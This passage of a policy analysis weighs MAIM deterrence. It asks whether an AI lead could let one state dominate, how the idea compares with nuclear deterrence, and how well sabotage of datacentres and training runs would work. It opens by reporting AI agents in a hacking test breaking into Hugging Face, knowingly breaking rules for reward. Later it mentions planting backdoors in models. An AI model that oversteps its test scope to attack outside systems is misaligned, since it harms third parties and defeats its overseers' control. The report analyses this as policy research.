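Accidents at the leading companies can be more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AIs will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This small loss of control happened during a test, without any bid for dominance that might have provoked a rival to intervene. Mazarr suspects that the main danger on the way to superintelligence may be a growing number of separate incidents,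 some malicious and some accidental. If so, MAIM would not reduce most of the danger, even if it deterred every bid for monopoly.

| Risk | Claimed effect of MAIM | Condition for the effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for strategic monopoly | States hold back, or rivals stop them | Rivals recognise the bid in time and can disable the project | Sabotage escalates into war |
| Loss of control in a hurried recursion | Delay, and a shift to less risky methods | Researchers and governments use the time for safety work | Secrecy and tampering make safety research harder |
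| Misuse by terrorists | None directly; this is the task of nonproliferation | Security keeps terrorists out while rival states can still get in | Weak security lets criminals steal model weights |
| Gradual surrender of decisions to AI | None directly | Governments would have to limit their own use of AI | States automate faster to compete in other ways |
| Accidents with deployed systems | None directly | Users would have to deploy AI more carefully | Attacks on datacentres interrupt services that people rely on |

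## Would a lead in AI let one state dominate the rest?

Sabotaging a nuclear power's most valuable industry is dangerous, and a government would need a very good reason to try it. Under MAIM, the main reason is that a state far enough ahead in AI could impose its will on all the others. A second reason is that the leader might lose control of its AI, but this won't persuade a government that doubts the danger. If a lead brought only richer companies and better drones, a rival would do better to try to catch up than to risk a war.

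Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, splits the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The first, which he gives a probability of about 70%, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second, at about 60%, is that China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. The third, also at about 60%, is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Each probability assumes the earlier claims are true, and Delaney multiplies them to get a 25% chance that things go as MAIM predicts. The figures are guesses, but if the first claim were half as likely, the total would fall to about 13%.

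### How a lead of months could become a gap of years

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example similar to the one in Hendrycks's interview, in which developers run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each at 100 times human pace. This gives them roughly the labour of a million people. The paper assumes that AI progress as a whole would speed up only tenfold, so ten years of progress would take one year. The tenfold figure is cautious and leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks such as slow experiments.

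Suppose a rival is seven months behind when the leader starts this recursion, which speeds up progress tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same starting point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. If the rival then starts an equally fast recursion, it stays seven months behind by the calendar, which is still 70 months of progress at the old pace. In general, a lead of *t* months and a speedup of *k* produce a gap equal to *kt* months of progress at the old pace.

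A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, makes the same point without the arithmetic. It explains why a recursion might count as a bid for dominance when ordinary AI development does not.

The gap would be smaller if the speedup soon levelled off or if spies stole the leader's model. But a stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run thousands of copies, and Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

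### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker state?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. For example, it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would remove the nuclear threat as well. AI might help do this by exposing submarines, locating every mobile missile launcher on land, or providing a missile shield. They suggest that the only state with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

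Nuclear weapons changed war because a country that has them, unlike the Aztecs facing Spain, can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that this threat would survive advanced AI. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom or swarms of AI-controlled drones would not make such a country safe to invade. For that, the attacker would need to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons in one strike or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

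A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can test the whole operation beforehand. If the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate. The attacker also couldn't be sure whether 99% or 99.9% was right. Superintelligence might improve the simulations, but Fearon points out that without real tests it would be very hard to know whether they had become more accurate or were badly misleading.

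Defenders also have many countermeasures, some of them cheap. They can add decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect command systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A missile shield would encourage rivals to deliver weapons by other routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

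This is a strong argument that a disarming strike would not be reliable, but it depends on defenders adapting in time. Fearon accepts that AI could make existing forces more vulnerable, and that politics and organisation would affect how quickly states responded. He doubts that a leader would plan an attack to exploit that vulnerability, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

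He also sets aside some of the most extreme possibilities, such as an AI that could brainwash generals. He argues that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the threats are limitless and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. This sensibly keeps a policy discussion manageable, but it doesn't prove that such powers are impossible, and Hendrycks and colleagues are partly worried about weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

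Nuclear weapons also protect a state from conquest better than from decline. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power, and neither requires an invasion. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of warheads in its arsenal. Fearon himself thinks that early users of advanced AI might seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A government might well consider covert sabotage to avoid such losses, but would have much less reason to bomb datacentres.

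Fearon expects the greater danger to come from individuals and small groups. AI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, or run influence campaigns that leave people unable to trust one another or their governments. The United States and China might share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

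### Slow and uneven arrival

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and argues that its advantages will often take years to appear because people must validate discoveries and manufacture goods. A state with a good design for a weapon, for example, still has to build it. He also thinks that fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex, and too subject to chance, for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If he is right, no state would get far ahead in everything at once.

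The leader in the earlier example has seven months before its rival begins its own recursion. In that time it might gain six years of progress in AI software, but it could hardly build six years' worth of ships, missiles and undersea sensors.

The leader might, however, use its AI to stop the rival from catching up. Delaney suggests that a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it built up its economy and then its armed forces. Such sabotage would need no new factories if it was done by hacking. Uneven progress is therefore only partly reassuring, because a state whose AI was far ahead in hacking and AI research could be dangerous even if it was ordinary in biology and shipbuilding.

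### How far behind is China?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state will get far enough ahead to dominate. In 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the RAND collection, also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, and so would have less reason to gamble on it.

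Measurements from 2026, including some that compare test scores, mostly agree that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is small. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the difference had fallen to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These numbers don't form a single trend, and a few per cent on a test may represent a large or small difference in what a model can do.

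Other measurements estimate how long Chinese models take to match American ones, which is more useful here because a recursion would multiply a lead measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. The most recent report, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026), warned that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese companies came under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

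The size of America's lead in AI depends on which skill is tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten leading American models at front-end coding (building what users see on a website or app). British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Given 41 known software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The American lead in hacking, which matters for both warfare and sabotage, was therefore much larger than the headline suggested.

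A short lead offers little reassurance if a recursion is possible. With a tenfold speedup, nine months would bring seven and a half years of ordinary progress. The present gap might also widen before a recursion begins. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says that Chinese companies have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by large-scale distillation, though it competes with these companies and has an interest in saying this. If it is right, a leader could widen its lead by keeping its best models to itself, because rivals can't copy outputs they never see. A leader in the middle of a recursion would have strong reason to do that.

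### What leaders believe

A government decides whether to attack based on what it believes. Karl Mueller, who led RAND's earlier study of preventive attack, argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual progress or capabilities. Leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming weapon may attack even if such a weapon is impossible.

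Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *b* that its rival's project will lead to domination. Let *D* be the harm it would suffer from domination and *w* the harm it expects from carrying out sabotage, including any retaliation. If it is confident that sabotage would work, it has reason to act when *bD* is greater than *w*, whatever the true probability of domination. If domination would be 20 times as bad as the expected result of a quiet cyberattack, any *b* above 5% is enough. If a missile strike would probably start a war, and its expected harm were half that of domination, *b* would have to be above 50%. A government could therefore have reason to carry out covert sabotage at a much lower *b* than it would need for a missile strike.

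Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate its military potential when a rival feels insecure. He admits this would be hard for the United States, where AI companies have a much louder voice than the government and attract investors by promising dramatic results. His advice also conflicts somewhat with MAIM. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should try to make China more worried about superintelligence, because China won't threaten sabotage to prevent something it doesn't fear. But the same worry might also lead China to attack.

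Beijing doesn't yet seem very worried. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors. He said they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be happy to let the Americans get there first if it expected to make better use of the technology. It would then want to spy on American companies more than sabotage them. These views could change quickly if a recursion began to produce obvious results.

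### What the answer means for sabotage deterrence

If a lead in AI would let one state dominate the rest, and governments believe this, rivals have good reason to take serious risks to stop the leader. But the leader also has more reason to gamble. With the earlier payoffs, a one-in-three chance of successful sabotage was enough to make racing alone no better than restraint. If domination raises the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 10, that chance has to be at least seven in nine, so the leader is harder to deter even though sabotage is more likely.

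If a lead in AI would let one state dominate but rivals don't believe it, nobody threatens the leader, and it may gain its monopoly unopposed. Wildeford and Delaney think China might fail to understand what is happening, and the United States might get a decisive advantage as a result.

**If a lead in AI would not let one state dominate, and governments know this**, a state that falls behind can copy the leader, steal from it or wait. The threat of sabotage would then do little except help prevent an accident with an uncontrolled AI. Leaving datacentres exposed to attack for that purpose would be hard to justify unless governments took the danger of such an accident very seriously.

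If a lead in AI would not let one state dominate the rest but governments believe it would, the threat of sabotage can still make them hold back, because deterrence depends partly on belief. They would be giving up dominance they could never have achieved, though the delay might help safety research. If deterrence failed, they could start a war over the same mistaken belief. It would be better to correct the mistake, but a government is unlikely to accept its rival's assurances about a secret project.

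Fearon recommends making second-strike capabilities more robust, which would help whether or not a lead in AI would let one state dominate the rest. It would make a disarming strike harder to carry out and give leaders less reason to fear one. But more secure nuclear forces would do little to reassure a government that feared being overtaken economically or subverted politically.

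## How far does the comparison with nuclear deterrence hold?

MAD discourages states from using a weapon they already have, whereas MAIM is meant to discourage them from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues described the two as similar because in both, a state holds back for fear of its rival's response. But Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear red lines and reliable retaliation, and argue that MAIM clearly lacks some of them and may lack the rest.

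| Feature | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that looks like a bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion |
| What the response destroys | Cities, armed forces, perhaps the whole country | Some or all of an AI project; at the top of the escalation ladder, other assets too |
| Must the ability to respond survive a first attack? | Yes, or the attacker could escape punishment | No, but the response must come before the project succeeds |
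| Must the victim identify the attacker? | Yes, to know where to retaliate | Not for the threat to deter a racer, but yes if the racer wants to punish sabotage |
| Size of the penalty | Far greater than any likely gain | Perhaps only a delay, set against possible dominance |
| Clarity of the forbidden act | High, despite some false alarms | Low, because AI improves gradually |

### Denial that depends on a decision

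Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state punishes an attack after it has happened, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state would try to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. This is deterrence by denial of an unusual kind, because the state has to attack to deny its rival success.

Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues asks how a country could avert attacks on its own AI projects. He groups defensive measures, such as concealment and spare capacity, with preventive attacks on the enemy's offensive forces, since both make an enemy attack less likely to succeed. But he points out that the defensive measures are mostly unconditional. A government pays for them beforehand, and its opponent has to take them as given. Sabotage is conditional because, however well a government has prepared, someone still has to order an attack on a nuclear power and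 may lose their nerve.

MAIM therefore aims at denial but shares a major weakness of punishment, the risk of escalation. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. This is much harder to believe of a missile strike on a datacentre than of a well-defended border.

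A closer nuclear precedent is the effort to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Wildeford and Delaney mention in a footnote that the red line is launching nuclear weapons for the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, but building them for everybody else. MAIM would apply the stricter rule to the United States and China. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An attack on an American or Chinese datacentre would be far riskier, and Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict with each other.

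Proponents want to stop superintelligence from being built at all because, if merely having one is dangerous, a threat to punish its misuse comes too late. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, so rivals can live with one another's arsenals. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

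### Does MAIM invert MAD?

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because the nuclear peace depended on secure second strikes, whereas MAIM makes early attack part of the system. He admits that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but thinks their political leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

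The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a model, supports his charge. The treaty left cities exposed, but not the submarines that made retaliation certain. An agreement not to fortify datacentres would expose the AI projects that rivals fear, much as if the Cold War powers had agreed to keep their missiles where the other side could easily destroy them.

The charge goes too far in one respect, because a country with vulnerable datacentres has less reason to panic than a Cold War government with vulnerable missiles. A first strike could have left that government unable to retaliate, but a country that loses its datacentres still has its nuclear forces, at least unless AI has made it possible to defeat them.

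But those nuclear forces also protect a state that wants to race. Wildeford and Delaney argue that rivals might be too afraid of retaliation to sabotage its AI projects. In 2018, for example, the United States said in its Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that Washington could go further by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

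Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American warning as evidence that vague red lines can deter. If they are right, the warning should also discourage China from launching a serious cyberattack on an American AI project, so MAD could weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on. China could choose milder sabotage to avoid provoking a nuclear response, but that would be less likely to stop the project.

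The most important difference is how long each threat lasts. A government with missiles on submarines can wait until it is sure that it has been attacked. Under MAIM, the threat may lapse as soon as the rival succeeds. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. A government that suspects a recursion but isn't sure must therefore weigh the risk of attacking by mistake against the risk of attacking too late.

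A false alarm in 1983 shows the value of being able to wait. As the political scientist Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly decided that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Even if he had been wrong, a country with a secure second strike could still have retaliated, but a government that mistakenly dismissed signs of a recursion might not get another chance to respond.

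A state trying to deter a rival's AI project would have worse evidence than governments had about nuclear weapons. After the first Soviet atomic test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, according to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw corroborating intelligence. There is unlikely to be a comparable way to detect the first superintelligence.

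### Who needs to know who did it?

Wildeford and Delaney say MAD worked partly because attribution was clear, so a country that was attacked would know whom to retaliate against. They expect attribution to be harder with AI, which might imitate another country's coding style and methods of operation. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that MAIM needs attribution.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right on the narrow point of attribution. MAD requires the victim of a forbidden act to know who committed it. Under MAIM, the forbidden act is a dangerous AI project, and rivals usually know who owns a giant datacentre.

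Attribution matters much more if a state wants to deter others from sabotaging it. Kreps and colleagues point out that a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Defences may not help enough either. Mueller notes that denial depends on an attempt requiring substantial resources. If an attack requires almost none, an attacker has little reason not to try it, even with a minuscule chance of success. Invading a country is always expensive, but some attacks on AI projects would need very little money or equipment.

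A government that could sabotage a rival's AI without being caught would risk little by doing so, which makes its threat more credible. But the low risk also makes such sabotage hard to restrain, because the government might use it to gain a commercial advantage, whether or not the AI was dangerous.

Anonymous sabotage also makes it difficult to reward restraint. A threat can change a state's behaviour only if the state believes it will be left alone if it complies. Suppose China stopped a recursion and its next ordinary model then failed for no obvious reason. China might conclude that the United States was still sabotaging it and that stopping had gained it nothing. The United States could deny this, but China would have no good way to check. China might also blame the wrong country, which is one way sabotage could lead to war. Under MAD, a state that refrains from attacking can at least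 see that nobody has attacked it.

### Is losing the project enough of a penalty?

Even if a state fully expects sabotage, the penalty may be too small to deter it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that if a state loses its programme whether it holds back or races, it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A general version of the earlier payoff calculation shows what the objection depends on. Let *G* be what a state gains by winning the race and *C* what it loses if sabotage wrecks its project, both compared with mutual restraint. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing is worthwhile when (1 − *s*)*G* is greater than *sC*, or in other words when

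*s* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

Rehman and colleagues in effect argue that *C* is close to zero, so racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is almost certain to succeed. The same logic underlies Mueller's point that a state has no reason not to attack if it would lose nothing by failing.

Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion mainly because he thinks *G* may be enormous. In the earlier example where domination was worth 10, *G* is 7 and *C* is 2, so the threshold is seven in nine. To lower it to one in three, *C* would have to rise to 14. Wrecking the project accounts for only 2 of those 14, so the other 12 would have to come from threats against other things the state values.

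MIRI's essay makes the same argument without the numbers. If disabling an AI project is too small a penalty to deter a state, its rivals have to threaten attacks on assets outside AI, or even general hostilities. This is deterrence by punishment, and it carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Raising the penalty makes MAIM more like MAD, but states still lack a clear red line for when the penalty applies.

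Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. If each act of sabotage has a 60% chance of success and the racer can rebuild and try again, the chance of stopping five attempts in a row is about 8% (0.6^5). In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. Even missile strikes had not halted development in any of them. He admits that this is a limited sample, and such games depend heavily on what their designers and players assume about sabotage.

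However, the claim that *C* is close to zero seems too strong. A state that holds back keeps its ordinary AI services and benefits from its rival's restraint, whereas a state whose datacentres are attacked may lose those services as well as the project. The objection would be much stronger if a state had to give up nearly all AI development to avoid sabotage. This is a problem for Abecassis's own alternative, which would put the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could monitor that line more easily, but a state would have to give up more to stay behind it.

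Sabotage may also reduce the value of a project it fails to stop. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden backdoors in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own AI with sensitive military work, the source of much of the hoped-for dominance. A false claim would be easy for China to make, though American officials might learn to ignore such claims if they repeatedly found no backdoors.

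Governments may also be more cautious than the formula assumes. Abecassis accepts that a risk-averse government might refuse a gamble that was favourable on average if the likely result was losing a huge investment or starting a conflict. But he thinks fear or ambition could also make leaders accept risks they would normally avoid. A government convinced that its rival was about to dominate it might consider restraint riskier than acting.

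### The reply that MAIM was never meant to be MAD

Hendrycks and Khoja say they drew a "pedagogical parallel" with MAD, and that the argument for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They find it unhelpful to test MAIM against the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They add that MAD has worked even though events have often strained its assumptions, as the false alarm of 1983 did.

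This answers the objection that MAIM can't work because it isn't MAD. A different mechanism may have different requirements, and a state could disable a rival's project without a secure second strike of its own. But the original paper used the comparison for more than teaching. It predicted a dynamic similar to MAD in which no power would dare to seek a strategic monopoly, and the Time article supported this prediction by crediting MAD with decades without catastrophic conflict. If the two mechanisms are so different, the record of nuclear deterrence provides very little evidence for MAIM. The history of preventive attacks, which is much less reassuring, is more relevant.

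Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection about the size of the penalty by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it only slows a racer down. That is true, and by that standard the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes could count as a partial success. But in those exercises the threat had failed to deter the racers, and both sides were carrying out sabotage. Slowing a rival by repeated attacks may still be better than letting it race freely, but it is low-level conflict, and the comparison with MAD had suggested that the threats would rarely have to be carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect most states to hold back once they understand how strongly rivals would respond. That expectation depends on the penalty being large enough, so lowering the standard of success isn't enough to answer the objection.

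Accepting the reply also means giving up much of the stability that the comparison suggested. Horowitz notes that the idea of strategic stability could in principle apply beyond nuclear weapons. By that standard, MAIM could be stable while nobody appeared to be racing, but not once one state seriously suspected another of starting a recursion, because the suspicious state would then be under pressure to attack before it was too late. MAD is most useful in that kind of crisis, when governments are frightened and badly informed.

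The comparison partly holds. Mutual vulnerability can give rivals a reason to hold back, and the Cold War practices of talking about red lines and keeping likely targets away from cities would also be useful under MAIM. But MAIM has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which let a government wait without losing its ability to respond. Good verification might partly make up for this, since a government that could see what was happening in its rival's datacentres would have less reason to attack on suspicion.

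## Can sabotage stop a frontier AI project?

Sabotage could probably delay a frontier AI project by months, or by a year or two if it destroyed most of the developer's chips. It is much less likely to stop one permanently. China trails the United States by an average of seven months, so the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate would bring China almost level, provided nobody was delaying China too. A six-month delay would be much less useful to governments that needed several years to negotiate a treaty.

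In practice, sabotage delays a project, and the attacker often can't tell by how much. The earlier payoff calculations simplified this by using *s* for the chance that sabotage succeeds, as if an attack either wrecked a project or left it untouched.

### Large buildings, lax security and scarce chips

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI developers couldn't fix their weaknesses soon without becoming much less competitive. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a datacentre takes three to five times as long to build underground, so one that would take a year on the surface would take three to five years. If a developer with a seven-month lead waited for the underground site, the added delay would be several times longer than its lead. But it could keep training on the surface during construction, in which case burial would mostly cost money. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AWS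 tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the United Arab Emirates was considering underground datacentres.

Lax security makes it easy for a well-funded state to steal from AI companies, but not necessarily to sabotage them. Copying a model's weights doesn't disrupt the project. However, an intruder who can read files can sometimes change them too, and at least learns what would be worth damaging.

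The supply of chips is another weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A blockade wouldn't affect the chips a developer already had, so it would limit a project's growth more than interrupt its current work. But it would make physical attacks much more effective, because the developer couldn't replace the chips it lost.

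### Covert tampering and cyberattack

Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran's enrichment programme back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

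An AI developer could probably recover from sabotage faster than Iran did from Stuxnet. A broken centrifuge has to be replaced, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. If they notice the tampering after three weeks, they lose about three weeks of work, plus the time needed to find and remove the cause. If nobody notices until the model is finished, the attack could waste a training run of several months. Stuxnet did as much damage as it did partly because Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts. Once a developer knows what to look for, the same method is unlikely to work again.

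Overt cyberattacks might not do much better. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. It seems quite difficult to do severe damage to a chosen target, rather than smaller and less specific damage. Hackers might shut down a datacentre, but if the hardware survives, the owner can restart it.

### Physical attack

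Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later. But after the raid Iraq put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret, and foreign intelligence agencies missed much of this work. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by years or brought it closer.

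In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said about a week later that the delay was one to two years. In February 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran again, and the nuclear programme was among their stated reasons. The 2026 attacks are too recent for a good estimate of the delay. The disagreement over the first attack points to a problem with managing an AI race by sabotage, because a government that can't tell whether it has gained a few months or two years won't know when it has to act again.

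Recent attacks on datacentres provide direct evidence too. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit several Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain sites were still effectively offline six months later. AWS had also concluded that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of datacentres that are meant to fail separately). Water used to put out fires caused some of the damage.

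Fairly cheap drones had put commercial datacentres out of action for at least half a year. Yet most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach. A frontier developer would find this harder, because it would need tens of thousands of free chips, and few are available. Justin Copie, chief executive of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that couldn't find other capacity might lose six months or more, whereas one that had reserved some elsewhere might lose only weeks.

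The longest delays would come from the attacks a government is least likely to order. Delaney thinks a few nuclear detonations high above the United States could set AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics across the country. But this would also be a nuclear attack on the whole American economy, and Delaney ranks it as the least likely option.

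Suppose a state racing to build superintelligence sees a 60% chance of a cyberattack that would delay its project by a month and a 5% chance of a missile strike that would delay it by a year. Each threat adds about 0.6 months to the expected delay, which gives the state little reason to give up the project. If the threat of a missile strike deters such a state, it is mainly because the strike might lead to war.

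### Chips or algorithms?

Iran had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the bombing of June 2025, and afterwards international inspectors could not establish where it was. The product of an AI project is much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer that keeps a copy elsewhere would lose the chips in an attack on the building, along with any training done since it last saved the model. Any copy a rival has stolen would survive too.

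The developer also keeps its algorithms, and these are improving quickly. Let *f* be the share of its chips that an attack destroys, and suppose better algorithms divide the computing power needed for a given capability by *g* each year. Even if the developer never replaces a chip, the ones it has left can do what the full set could have done after

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g* years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for recent models and cites an older estimate of about three for 2012 to 2023. These values give the following delays.

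| Share of chips destroyed | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 99% | 50 months | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The lower values of *g* are probably a better guide to sabotage. MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less computing power. A project close to superintelligence would be trying to do something for the first time, which is harder.

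Even the lower values may make the delay look too short. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a developer that lost 90% of them would also improve its algorithms more slowly. Many improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in scale, falling back from 10^25 operations to 10^24 would reduce it from 4 to about 3.1, which would lengthen the delay only slightly. Davidson is asking whether AI research could take off without more chips, and also expects the effect to be small there, given how companies probably measure algorithmic progress.

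Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that chips are a less decisive target than they seemed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can do very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in about a month, and 10,000 could do it in about ten months. A developer that lost its largest datacentre might therefore still train a model of this class at a much smaller one. A blockade of new chips also looks less effective, since algorithms would go on improving without them.

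But Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. In an intelligence recursion, the researchers would be AIs running on chips, so destroying half the chips would remove about half the workforce. Attacks on datacentres should therefore do more to interrupt a recursion than to stop a developer from training one more model.

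A short interruption would not help a rival catch up much. If a recursion is ten times as fast as ordinary research, and an attack stops it for a month while the rival continues at the ordinary pace, the leader can make up the lost ground in about three days after it restarts. The month is useful mainly for negotiating or preparing another attack.

A government could try to eliminate expertise by killing researchers, as Israel has done with Iranian nuclear scientists. Delaney includes assassinations among the things China might conceivably do. But many people at several companies know how to train frontier models, and a campaign of assassinations would be very hard to present as a limited act against one dangerous project.

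### How many targets are there?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that states could carry out the physical attacks that MAIM threatens. Mazarr later restated the argument, saying that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

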